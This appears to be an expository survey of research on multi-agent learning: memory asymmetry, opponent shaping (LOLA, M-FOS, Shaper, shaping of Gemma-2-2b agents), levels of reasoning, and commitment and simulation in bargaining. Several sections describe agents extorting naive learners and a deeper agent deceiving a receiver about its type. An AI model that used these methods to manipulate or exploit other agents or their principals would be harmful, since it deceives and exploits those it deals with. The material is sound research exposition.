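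Matching pennies shows how this works. Let Y win when the coins match, and let X have no memory. X shows heads with probability 1/2 + d, so d measures how far X leans towards heads. Y remembers X's last move, and shows heads with probability h after X showed heads and t after X showed tails. Y's average payoff is then

4d × ((h + t)/2 − 1/2) + 4(h − t) × d².

If Y ignores its memory, h equals t and the last term disappears. If X then shows too many heads, Y shifts towards heads, X shifts towards tails, and Y follows. Under the learning rule used here, which gradually makes moves with higher payoffs more likely, the players circle the equilibrium without reaching it.

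Memory changes this because Y learns at different speeds after X shows heads and after X shows tails. Suppose X shows heads 60% of the time. Y gains by showing more heads after either move, but it responds to heads more often than to tails, so h tends to rise faster than t. If X shows tails more often, t tends to fall faster than h. Measured in log-odds, the gap between h and t keeps widening until X shows both faces equally often.

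Once h is greater than t, Y tends to copy X's last move, and the d² term lowers X's payoff whenever X favours heads or tails. With h = 0.7 and t = 0.3, X loses 0.016 a round if it shows heads 60% of the time and 0.144 at 80%. As X learns to reduce these losses, it moves towards showing heads and tails equally often. Y's memory then no longer helps it predict X, and both players average 0, so Y has a lasting influence on X's behaviour but gains no lasting payoff from it.

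Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe proved in *Global Behavior of Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Games with Memory Asymmetry* (2024) that, in matching pennies, X ends up playing both moves with equal probability from any starting point. If Y initially tends to do the opposite of X's last move, play may move away from equilibrium before it turns back. It is still a conjecture that this kind of learning always converges in other zero-sum games. In simulated games with four moves, X reached equilibrium except in one game, whose only equilibrium left some moves unused. In that game, Y's strategy converged instead.

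Giving both players memory removes the stabilising effect. In *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium*, Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe studied two learners who each remember one round. The learners' strategies moved away from equilibrium and spent longer and longer near the extremes, although the equilibrium requires no memory.

### When everyone's memory grows together

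Longer memory looks more favourable to cooperation in models where all players have the same memory. Schmid and colleagues report that in earlier models of this kind, including a 2017 one by Christian Hilbe and others, cooperation was more likely to evolve when players remembered more rounds. Glynatsi and colleagues found the same for players who track the order of the opponent's moves, in simulations with memories of one to three rounds. Each simulation started with a population that always defected and introduced random new strategies one at a time, each of which either took over or died out.

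Cooperation in these simulations depended on what Glynatsi and colleagues call partner strategies, and rose as they became more common. A player with such a strategy is never the first to defect and gives the opponent no reason to defect. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, a partner who remembers the opponent's last two moves always cooperates if both were cooperative. If one was a defection, the partner cooperates with a probability of at most 5/6, averaged over the two possible orders. If both were defections, the probability is at most 2/3.

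*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* reports a stronger result for large populations. With 1,000 players and a 1% chance that a player tries a random strategy, populations with two rounds of memory reached the highest possible payoff in virtually every game tested. Populations with one round of memory also reached it in the prisoner's dilemma, but often not in snowdrift games, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. In many snowdrift games a pair earns the most by taking turns, but the one-round populations tended to settle on strategies that kept one player in the better role for long periods. Strategies that alternated every round could not replace these strategies.

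These findings are compatible with those of Schmid and colleagues. When everyone draws from the same set of strategies, a strategy that spreads increasingly meets copies of itself, so its success depends on how much two players with equal memory earn together. Schmid and colleagues also find that, at a cost of 0.2, pairs with equal memory earn more when both remember more. Longer memory is a disadvantage only when the two players' memories differ and neither player can change its kind of memory.

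The models also differ in how players learn. In a population, players can copy someone else's successful strategy, while Schmid and colleagues' players each have to find their own. When Schmid and colleagues let players copy their opponent 5% of the time, as far as their memory allowed, the payoffs of unequal players moved closer together. Memory-one players then kept up with reactive opponents at more cost levels.

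Unequal memory doesn't by itself rule out cooperation. Glynatsi and colleagues prove that partner strategies sustain cooperation in equilibrium even if the opponent has a longer memory. If a player with a short memory already uses such a strategy, an opponent who remembers more can't earn more by abandoning cooperation. The theorem doesn't guarantee that two learners will reach that equilibrium.

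It is hard to test whether the disadvantage of longer memory persists when a player remembers more than two rounds, because there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ deterministic memory-three strategies and Schmid and colleagues' simulations typically try no more than a billion. *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe, 2024) derives some exact results for longer memories in the donation game, but these concern symmetries in how strategies change over time, not which player wins. *Evolutionary hypergame dynamics* (2025) applies Schmid and colleagues' learning rule to players who differ in their available moves rather than their memory. Each player has only two of the three possible moves, which are cooperating, defecting and staying out of the game.

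## Steering an agent by modelling how it learns

The learners in the last section changed their strategies to raise their own payoffs, but neither considered how its moves affected what the other would learn. A player who does consider this can gain a great deal. Suppose a supplier's agent sets its price each month based on which prices have earned the most so far. A buyer's agent that knows this can turn down high prices for several months, even when it needs the part, until the supplier's agent learns to charge less.

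Researchers call this opponent shaping, which means choosing moves for their effect on what a learning opponent will later do. In a simple case, a player extorts an adapting opponent by keeping one strategy throughout. A player who can follow or predict the opponent's learning can also change strategy at the right moment, which can earn more than any fixed strategy.

### Misleading a learner that has no regret

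*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a repeated game between a learner, who follows a standard learning algorithm, and an optimiser, who knows roughly how that algorithm works. The learner's regret is what it would have earned by playing the single best action in every round against the same moves by the optimiser, minus what it actually earned. With a no-regret algorithm, regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the optimiser does. Many of these algorithms are also mean-based, meaning they rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is clearly behind the best. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) lists Multiplicative Weights, Hedge and Online Gradient Descent as examples.

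A natural benchmark for the optimiser is the Stackelberg value of the stage game. This is the most it could earn by publicly committing to a mix of moves, if the learner then chose a best reply and broke ties in the optimiser's favour. Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the optimiser can get as close as it likes to this value against any no-regret learner by playing one fixed mix throughout.

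In some games it can earn more. This is their example, with the optimiser's payoff first and 0.1 standing in for a small number that depends on the learner's algorithm:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the optimiser commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the optimiser loses 2 a round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0 on average whichever column the learner picks. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

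Now let the optimiser play Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner who always picks the action with the highest total so far:

| Rounds | Optimiser plays | Learner plays | Optimiser earns per round | Learner earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 0.1 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −1 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 2 | 0 |

The optimiser averages 0.9 a round. Mid would have lost the learner 1 in each of the first 500 rounds and earned it 1 in each of the last 500, so its total doesn't catch up until the end. The learner finishes with a total of 0, and no single action would have earned more, so it has no regret. Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan works against any mean-based learner and earns close to 1 a round in a long game.

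The optimiser follows a timetable fixed in advance, so it doesn't need to remember anything the learner did. The timetable exploits the learner's memory. If the learner counted only the last 100 rounds, it would switch to Mid about 50 rounds after the optimiser switched to Bottom, and the same timetable would earn the optimiser about −0.8 a round. But an optimiser that knew about the shorter memory would choose a different timetable.

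To plan its moves, the optimiser only needs to track the running totals for the learner's actions. It can calculate these totals from its own moves and the learner's payoff table. The totals are a recursive memory in the sense of the earlier theorems, because the latest round is enough to update them. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best plan.

### Swap regret and what the defence costs

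The learner's swap regret is the most it could have gained by applying a rule such as "whenever I played Right, play Mid instead" to the whole game. In the example, that rule would have earned the learner 450 more points. Deng and colleagues prove that if a learner's swap regret per round goes to zero, the optimiser cannot beat the Stackelberg value in the long run.

The proof groups the rounds by the learner's move. In the rounds where the learner played Right, the optimiser played some mix of its own moves. If the learner has no swap regret, Right must be a best reply to that mix, or very nearly. The optimiser could then have committed to the mix from the start and earned the same, so its average over these rounds cannot exceed the Stackelberg value. The same reasoning applies to Left and Mid. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, an optimiser facing such a learner can do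 no better than repeat one mix of moves, so remembering the game gains it practically nothing.

In general, no defence weaker than low swap regret is enough. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, prove that if an algorithm can build up a swap regret of R, there is a game in which an optimiser playing against it earns R/2 more than the Stackelberg total. But ordinary no-regret algorithms are safe in zero-sum games, and also in games where the learner has only two actions, because low regret then implies low swap regret.

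The defence can slow learning. Over T rounds with N actions, efficient algorithms guarantee regret of order √(T log N), but Mansour and colleagues cite a swap-regret guarantee of order √(TN log N). With 100 actions, the second bound is ten times as large, so a learner may need 100 times as many rounds to guarantee the same average regret. These are worst-case bounds, and a learner may lose much less in practice.

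The defence becomes more complex when the learner has private information. Suppose the learner is a buyer whose need for the product varies from round to round and is known only to the buyer. Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each level of need doesn't protect the buyer. The defence they prove sufficient treats every complete plan, which assigns an action to each level, as a separate option. Three actions and ten levels give 59,049 plans. Mansour and colleagues conjecture that this kind of exponential growth is unavoidable.

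The time needed to steer a learner can also protect it. According to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), an optimiser needs exponentially many rounds even to get near the Stackelberg value against some mean-based no-regret algorithms.

Low regret has a different drawback in the prisoner's dilemma, where a no-regret learner that chooses between the two moves ends up defecting almost always. This is because regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, and defecting earns more than cooperating against any given move. Nobody can exploit this learner, but with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 it earns 1 a round against tit-for-tat when it could have earned 3 by cooperating.

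### LOLA: looking one step ahead

Research on opponent shaping in machine learning mostly concerns agents that learn whole strategies, such as the probabilities in a memory-one strategy, so they can learn to reciprocate. The usual opponent is a naive learner, which repeatedly adjusts its strategy in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest, treating the other player's strategy as fixed. Two naive learners in the prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting.

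Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a learner, LOLA, that anticipates the opponent's next adjustment. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two players' strategies and V₁ and V₂ their payoffs. A naive learner would change θ₁ by δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁, where δ is the size of its steps. LOLA instead tries to raise the payoff it will have after the opponent has taken a naive step of size η. This adds a second term:

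change in θ₁ = δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

In the added term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much player 1 would gain from a change in player 2's strategy, and the last factor measures how much player 1 can influence the direction in which player 2 learns. With more than one parameter per player, the products become matrix products.

The donation game with b = 3 and c = 1 shows what this does. Let Y cooperate with probability y whatever happens, and let X cooperate with probability p after Y cooperates and q after Y defects. Y gains from cooperating more only if p − q is above 1/3. The two terms push X's strategy in these directions (leaving out the common factor δ):

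| | Naive term | Added term |
|---|---|---|
| p | −y | +3η × (3 − (p − q)) |
| q | −(1 − y) | −3η × (3 − (p − q)) |

A naive X lowers both probabilities until it never cooperates. With η = 0.2, the added term outweighs the naive one for p, so p rises to 1 while q falls to 0. X ends up playing tit-for-tat, Y learns to cooperate, and both earn 2. With η = 0.15, the added term is weaker and p settles at about 0.78. Y still learns to cooperate fully, but X earns 2.22 and Y 1.33. The same rule can therefore produce reciprocity or exploitation, depending on how strongly X expects Y to react.

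In experiments by Foerster and colleagues, two LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat, while two naive learners defected. A more elaborate learner that anticipated LOLA's adjustments gained nothing extra, which suggested that LOLA was hard to exploit. The basic method requires the agent to know the opponent's payoffs and current strategy, but one version estimates the strategy from the opponent's moves.

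### Treating the opponent's learning as the environment

LOLA accounts for only the opponent's next adjustment to its strategy. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed this limit by adding an outer game on top of the original game. Each step of the outer game is a whole episode of the original game, after which the opponent updates its strategy. The shaping agent, M-FOS, chooses its strategy for the next episode and learns by trial and error to maximise its total payoff over 100 episodes. It doesn't need a model of how the opponent learns, because the opponent's learning is part of its environment.

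In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays −1 each, mutual defection −2, and a lone defector gets 0 while the cooperator gets −3. The average scores were:

| Match | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Naive against naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA against naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS against naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS against LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |

The naive learner does worse against M-FOS than it would by always defecting, which guarantees a payoff of at least −2. No fixed extortionate strategy could keep an opponent below that for long. M-FOS begins with something close to tit-for-tat. Once the naive learner cooperates, M-FOS switches between extortion and plain defection, and the learner adjusts too slowly to keep up. When Lu and colleagues replaced the naive learner with one that always found the best reply in time, M-FOS played something close to ordinary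 extortion and earned −0.71.

The win over LOLA is less certain. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two different optimisation methods and reported the better result for each match. With the other method, M-FOS and LOLA scored −1.03 and −1.02, which is nearly what they would score under mutual cooperation.

M-FOS had no memory of earlier episodes in these matrix games. It observed both players' current strategies directly, and these determined how its opponents would learn next. Agents can normally observe much less. An agent that sees only moves needs a record of them to infer its opponent's strategy and how that strategy is changing.

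### What memory adds to shaping

Khan, Willi and colleagues (2023) distinguish memory within an episode from memory across episodes in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. An agent needs memory within an episode to reward and punish its opponent's moves, as tit-for-tat does. Memory across episodes lets it track how the opponent's strategy changes from one update to the next. Their agent, Shaper, has both because it is a single neural network that carries its internal state from each episode to the next.

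They compared it with M-FOS and with the Good Shepherd, an earlier method that trains an agent on the same long-run objective but gives it at most one round of memory. Each faced a naive learner, with the same payoff scale as before in the prisoner's dilemma:

| Agent | Prisoner's dilemma: agent, opponent | Matching pennies: agent, opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −2.0, −2.0 | 0.0, 0.0 |
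| Good Shepherd | −1.0, −1.3 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| M-FOS | −0.6, −2.3 | 0.8, −0.8 |
| Shaper | −0.1, −2.8 | 0.9, −0.9 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with one round of memory escapes mutual defection if its training takes the opponent's learning into account. More memory then lets it gain a much larger share of the payoff. In matching pennies, the right training objective gives no advantage without memory, because the opponent can learn to randomise against any fixed strategy. An agent with memory can see which action the opponent is favouring and keep adjusting its own play to exploit that.

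Khan and colleagues also tested Shaper after erasing its memory between episodes. In matching pennies with episodes of two rounds, its score fell from 0.5 to 0. With episodes of 100 rounds, it scored 0.5 with or without the erasure, presumably because 100 rounds are enough to work out the opponent's current strategy. In a prisoner's dilemma where the opponent stopped learning after two episodes, Shaper detected and exploited the frozen strategy, earning −0.8, compared with −1.25 without memory across episodes.

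Sometimes the environment makes memory unnecessary. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coins, and each loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. The Good Shepherd exploited naive learners in this game at least as well as Shaper did. Khan and colleagues found that the positions of players and coins often revealed what the players had just done.

Shaping can also benefit the opponent. In a larger grid game based on the prisoner's dilemma, two naive learners playing each other earned 5.56 each per episode. When Shaper played a naive learner, Shaper earned 22.44 and the naive learner earned 21.49. Shaper collected most of the "defect" coins early, which left its opponent mainly with "cooperate" coins. The opponent then learned to prefer them.

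The naive learners in these experiments are easy to exploit. In matching pennies, the better of always showing heads and always showing tails would at least have broken even, so a learner that averages −0.9 has a regret of at least 0.9 a round. A no-regret algorithm that updated after every round would hold any shaper to about 0 a round in a long game. The large payoffs are therefore evidence about slow learners that update between episodes, and don't show that every learner is exploitable.

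### Shaping language-model agents

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) applied the approach to Gemma-2-2b, a language model with about two billion parameters. Two copies played episodes of 20 rounds, answering each prompt with a single token such as "C" or "D". The naive copy saw the last round's moves, and training updated its weights after every episode. The shaper also saw how often each outcome had occurred since the start of a five-episode trial. Training updated the shaper's weights only at the end of the trial, to raise its total payoff over the five episodes.

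The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In chicken, if one player went straight and the other swerved, the first got 3 and the second got 1. If both swerved, each got 2, and if they crashed, each lost 5. In the stag hunt, each player got 4 if both hunted stag, but a player who hunted stag alone got nothing.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
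| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, the shaper raised its opponent's payoff as much as its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, it first cooperated enough to keep the opponent cooperating, then gradually stopped. The opponent kept cooperating for a payoff near 0, although defecting would have earned it at least 1. By then the opponent had probably almost stopped trying other moves, and a learner that kept experimenting might have recovered.

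Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the shaper benefited simply from seeing more by giving one of two naive learners a running count of outcomes within each episode. The count made no difference in the prisoner's dilemma (1.00 each) or in matching pennies (−0.05 and 0.05). In chicken, the learner with the count earned 2.60 against 1.38, but this apparent advantage came from how its opponent played at the start. When the researchers changed that initial play by relabelling the opponent's moves, the learner with the count earned 1.00 and its opponent 3.00.

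A longer record within the episode therefore gave no leverage to an agent that ignored its opponent's learning. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of modelling the learner, because the shaper also kept its record across episodes and its training rewarded payoffs over the whole trial. Khan and colleagues' results suggest that both differences matter and that their relative importance depends on the game.

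The experiment also depends on retraining the opponent's weights after every 20 rounds of play. This reasonably models a system that learns continually from its interactions, but many language-model agents keep the same weights throughout a relationship and adapt only in context, responding differently as the record in their input grows.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that adapting in context is enough to make an agent exploitable. They trained small sequence models, the same broad kind of network as a language model, on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. One agent learned by playing against randomly drawn memory-one strategies. Because it did not know in advance which strategy it was facing, it learned to identify the opponent from the first moves and then switch to a good reply. They then froze this agent's weights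 and trained a new agent against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. The frozen agent could still read the whole history of the game, and because it used that history to find its best reply, the extortioner could steer it.

### When both sides shape

LOLA assumes that the opponent it is shaping is a naive learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant". Each agent pushes ahead, expecting the other to give way, as *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) explains. This did little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, where two LOLA agents averaged −1.09 in tests by Lu and colleagues, close to full cooperation. In their game of chicken, where a crash gives each player −100, two LOLA agents averaged −85.96.

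M-FOS agents scored better against each other, with −1.01 in the prisoner's dilemma and −0.01 in chicken. Lu and colleagues had first trained them against naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) likewise describes M-FOS as commonly learning to exploit when it trains against naive learners and to reciprocate when it trains against itself.

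In the experiments in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, agents that had learned to extort naive learners became cooperative once they trained against each other. The paper's explanation is that an extortionate strategy rewards the other player for cooperating more, so when two extortioners meet, each can raise its own payoff by cooperating more. As both do so, their strategies become fairer.

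However, the agents must first learn extortion, and they can learn it only by playing against opponents that visibly learn. Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents reached cooperation, while groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. No agent in the latter groups updated its strategy between episodes, so the agents had no evidence that rewarding cooperation would change an opponent.

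The same account explains why LOLA cooperates with itself when it looks a few adjustments ahead but not when it looks 20 ahead. With a short look-ahead, the opponent each agent models stays close to the real one, which is also an extortioner. Over 20 adjustments, the modelled opponent becomes a naive learner that has given in, so both agents keep demanding terms that neither accepts, and both end up worse off than with the short look-ahead.

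The training method also matters. A naive learner usually updates on a batch of many games at once, so one move has only a tiny effect on what it learns. The learning-aware method counts these effects in full by adding them up over all later games in the batch. Early in a trial, its agents encouraged naive learners to cooperate, and towards the end they exploited them. Agents that used the M-FOS update with the same network gave too much weight to immediate payoffs, defected from the start and earned less.

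Weis and colleagues obtained cooperation without separate naive learners or a special update rule. Their agents played half of their games against another learning agent and half against random memory-one strategies, without being told which. Each agent was a naive learner within a game because it adapted to its opponent. It was also a shaper across games because training adjusted its weights to exploit such adaptation. The agents learned to cooperate with each other. Two agents that started with extortionate strategies also became cooperative, both within a game and over training. The evidence comes from small networks in one type of game, so it is unclear whether large language models would do the same.

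Cooperation disappeared when the agents trained only against each other. Both agents also ended up defecting when Weis and colleagues told each one at the start of a game whether it was facing another learner and, if not, its opponent's exact strategy. An agent with this information doesn't have to work out whom it is facing during the game, so its opponent has much less opportunity to shape it.

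## Reasoning about the other's reasoning, and when knowing less wins

The shapers in the last section gained by predicting how an opponent would learn. An agent can also try to predict how an opponent will reason, including what the opponent expects from it. Reasoning one step further than the opponent usually helps in purely competitive games, but it can put the agent at a disadvantage in games where both sides can lose, because an agent that foresees exactly what its opponent will do may have no better option than to give way.

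### Levels of reasoning

Researchers often use levels to describe how deeply a player models its opponent's reasoning. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as repeating a habit, without considering how the opponent reasons. A level-1 player assumes that the opponent is at level 0 and plays the best reply. A level-2 player does the same for a level-1 opponent, and so on.

De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, simulated agents of this kind. Their level-0 agent expects the opponent to keep playing whatever it has mostly played before. Suppose A and B play rock-paper-scissors repeatedly, and both have mostly played paper so far:

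- At level 0, A expects paper from B again and plays scissors.
- At level 1, A looks at its own record of paper, concludes that B will play scissors, and plays rock.
- At level 2, A looks at B's record of paper and concludes that B expects scissors from A. B should then play rock, so A plays paper.

An agent therefore uses its opponent's past moves to reason at even levels and its own past moves to reason at odd levels. If it remembered only its opponent's moves, it could not reason at level 1, however clever it was.

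The agents don't know how deeply their opponents reason. Each makes a prediction at every level it is capable of and keeps a confidence score for each level above 0. A level's score falls when its prediction is wrong. The score rises when the prediction is right and no lower level above 0 made the same prediction. A level-2 agent can therefore end up playing like a level-1 or level-0 agent if that works better.

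### How much each level earns

De Weerd and colleagues matched each agent with an opponent one level below it and varied the agents' learning speeds from 0 (never learns) to 1 (considers only the latest round). Each rock-paper-scissors match lasted 20 rounds. In a longer game called Limited Bidding, each player has tokens numbered 1 to 5 and plays one per round, and the higher token wins. Players can't reuse tokens, so they have to plan ahead. Each pair played 50 games of Limited Bidding in a row.

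| Match | Rock-paper-scissors | Limited Bidding |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 against level 0 | Level 1 wins on average if its learning speed is above 0.1 | Level 1 wins on average if its learning speed is above 0.08 |
| Level 2 against level 1 | Level 2 wins, by slightly less | Level 2 wins on average if its learning speed is above 0.12 |
| Level 3 against level 2 | Level 3 wins by a small margin, but can lose to a slow learner | Level 3 barely wins |
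| Level 4 against level 3 | The faster learner wins | Neither has an advantage |

The gains shrink because an opponent that can't understand the deeper agent becomes erratic. When a level-3 agent meets a level-2 agent, both begin at level 0 and move up as their predictions succeed. Once the level-3 agent plays at level 2, its opponent's predictions all fail, so the opponent loses confidence and drops back to level 0. The level-3 agent tries to exploit this by playing at level 1, but the opponent recognises that and moves up again, so the level-3 agent has to keep adjusting even though it has the better model.

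De Weerd and colleagues found the same pattern in a version of rock-paper-scissors with five moves, each beaten by exactly one other, so the usual game's three moves probably don't fully explain it. Having so few moves might still limit the value of deep reasoning, since a level-3 A in the example above would play scissors, just as it would at level 0.

An agent's learning speed also determines how long it remembers. A level-0 agent that considers only the latest round is easy for a level-1 opponent to predict. One that learns more slowly keeps older evidence and so often has only a slight preference between moves. A small error in the opponent's model can then produce a wrong prediction. A longer memory therefore gave level-0 agents some protection, but those that never learned lost nearly every round.

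In additional tests with rock-paper-scissors, agents gained more from remembering the opponent's past behaviour than from modelling its reasoning, but in Limited Bidding, modelling brought benefits that memory alone did not. The program that won an international rock-paper-scissors competition in 2000 combined the two, looking for patterns in its opponent's moves and allowing for the opponent doing the same to it.

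These results depend on the agents always choosing the move that looks best. All the games have a minimax value of 0, so an agent that randomised well would break even against an opponent of any level. Partial randomness also helps. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where each move loses to two others, a level-0 agent that considers only the latest round picks at random between two equally good replies, so a level-1 opponent predicts the wrong one half the time.

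*Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), by the same researchers, reports a similar limit when agents traded with each other. Level-1 agents made better trades, and level-2 agents did better still because they considered what competing offers others might make. Returns diminished above level 2.

### Deceiving a shallower agent

In bargaining, a deeper agent can gain by misleading its opponent about what kind of agent it is. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, simulated this in an ultimatum game of 12 rounds. In each round, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money. (The paper numbers its levels from −1, so the levels here are one higher.)

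The receiver is at level 1 and thinks the sender must be at level 0. It considers three kinds of sender: one that makes random offers and two simple bargainers. The bargainers start with offers near zero and raise them after each refusal, one until it would keep only 0.1 for itself and the other until it would keep only 0.5. The receiver refuses a bargainer's low offers until they stop improving, but accepts everything from a random sender because refusing achieves nothing.

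A level-2 sender can work this out. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a simple bargainer would almost never make, and the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply and the receiver keeps accepting them. The low offers don't look suspicious, because a random sender is as likely to make twelve low offers as any other particular series of twelve. The deceptive senders kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

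A longer memory would not have corrected the receiver's mistake. The receiver updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability only among the opponents it already considers possible, and a sender that models the receiver is not one of them. Alon and colleagues argue that any such hierarchy has this limit, because an agent that could fully model a deeper opponent would also have to model itself.

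### Noticing a deception without understanding it

The receiver can still notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues gave it two checks to run on each kind of sender it knows. First, it checks whether the offers look typical of that kind. It compresses the actual offers with gzip, a file-compression program, and compares the result with simulated offers, because a repetitive series compresses into a smaller file than a varied one. Second, it checks whether it has earned about as much as it should have from that kind of sender. If no known kind passes both checks, the receiver stops relying on its model and refuses every offer for the rest of the game.

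Refusing everything costs the receiver money too. But the deceptive sender can predict when the receiver will start doing this, so it varies its offers more and gives more away. In one group of settings, this reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender that had to keep half of the money often found deception no longer worthwhile and did not do business with the receiver.

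The receiver therefore doesn't need a deeper model to defend itself, but its defence relies on the sender having one, because a sender that could not foresee the refusals would have no reason to change its behaviour. In a zero-sum game, where cooperation gains nothing, the receiver instead plays the strategy that guarantees the minimax value.

The main drawback of the checks is false alarms. With strict settings, the receiver broke off with senders whose offers really were random, and lost money it could have accepted. Some settings more than halved its earnings against the less demanding deceiver, and no single setting was best against every sender. The deceiver also knew exactly how the checks worked, so it could stay just inside the limits for as long as that was profitable. The checks should be more reliable in a longer game, because chance evens out over more offers. Memory can therefore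 help the receiver detect a deception that it cannot explain.

### When the better predictor gives way

The receiver's threat to refuse everything changes the sender's behaviour because the sender believes it. The same mechanism can let a player with no model of its opponent beat one that predicts perfectly. The standard illustration is the game of chicken, here with these payoffs:

| | B yields | B goes straight |
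|---|---|---|
| A yields | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A goes straight | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If neither can predict the other, in one equilibrium each yields half the time. Yielding then earns 3 or 1 with equal chance, and going straight earns 4 or 0, so both moves average 2.

Now suppose A can predict B's move perfectly, and B has committed to going straight. A can get 1 by yielding or 0 by going straight, so it yields, and B gets 4. A's foresight has halved its own payoff and doubled B's, compared with the equilibrium where neither could predict the other. B doesn't need to remember anything, and it only needs to know that A will see the commitment and respond to it.

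A supplier's agent might be in B's position if its owner has fixed the price in instructions the agent cannot change. A buyer's agent that has read those instructions has no reason to haggle, but one that hasn't might hold out for a discount. A supplier that expected this would have less to gain from fixing the price.

The argument has three premises:

- **B commits first.** If A had already committed itself to going straight, B would do better to yield.
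- **The commitment is credible.** If A went straight, B would prefer to yield and get 1. A B that could still change its mind would do so, and an accurate predictor would know that. Good prediction therefore protects A against bluffs, but not against real commitments.
- **A responds to its prediction.** Foresight hurts A only because A takes the best payoff still available once B's move is settled.

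The extortioner that leaves its strategy running and stops paying attention relies on the same premises.

### Refusing in advance

A can remove B's incentive to commit by switching to a policy of yielding only if it predicts that B will yield. Going straight then earns B 0, and yielding earns it 3. If B knows A's policy, it yields, and both get 3. A's ability to predict now helps both players, because A can make its move depend on B's.

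This policy is also a commitment. If B goes straight anyway, A would do better to abandon the policy and yield. B must also learn of the policy before making its own commitment, because after that it can no longer change course in response.

Whether A should adopt the policy depends on how many opponents would respond to it. Suppose a share q of them go straight whatever A does, while the rest commit to going straight only if that earns them more. If A always gives in, everyone goes straight and A earns 1. If A refuses, it earns 3 against those who respond and 0 against the others, for an average of 3 × (1 − q). Refusing is better if q is below 2/3. At q = 1/3, for example, A averages 2.

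Committing is risky because both sides may do it before either learns what the other has done. Suppose that players who haven't committed always yield. Choosing whether to commit is then a game of chicken with the same payoffs as the original. If each player commits half the time, a quarter of all pairs collide and get nothing. Better prediction doesn't end the contest here, because the players now compete to commit first.

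### Simulating the other player

An agent could predict another AI agent almost perfectly by running a copy of it. In 2023, Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer analysed games in which one player can pay a fee to simulate the other and see its move before choosing its own. They found that if the only obstacle to cooperation is that the simulating player can't trust the other, simulation can create equilibria that are better for both. In other games, simulation leaves both players worse off.

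An example shows how simulation can build trust. A buyer's agent can pay a supplier in advance or walk away. If it walks away, both get 0. If it pays and the supplier delivers, both get 1. If it pays and the supplier keeps the money without delivering, the supplier gets 2 and the buyer loses 1. Without simulation, the supplier would never deliver, so the buyer walks away.

Suppose the buyer can now simulate the supplier for a fee of 0.1. In one equilibrium, the buyer simulates half the time and pays the supplier only if the simulation shows that the supplier will deliver. The other half of the time, it pays without simulating. The supplier delivers 90% of the time.

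| | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Buyer, paying without checking | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Buyer, simulating first | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Supplier, delivering | 1 |
| Supplier, keeping the money | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

Neither player can gain by changing its behaviour, and both earn more than 0. The supplier gains slightly more than the buyer, although only the buyer can look ahead.

Simulation can do harm when cooperation depends on a secret. Suppose a supplier and a buyer could both gain by sharing a workspace, which the supplier protects with a code, but the buyer could gain even more by stealing its contents. A buyer that has to guess the code would probably fail, so it prefers to cooperate. But if the buyer can easily simulate the supplier and read the code from the simulation, the supplier won't open the workspace.

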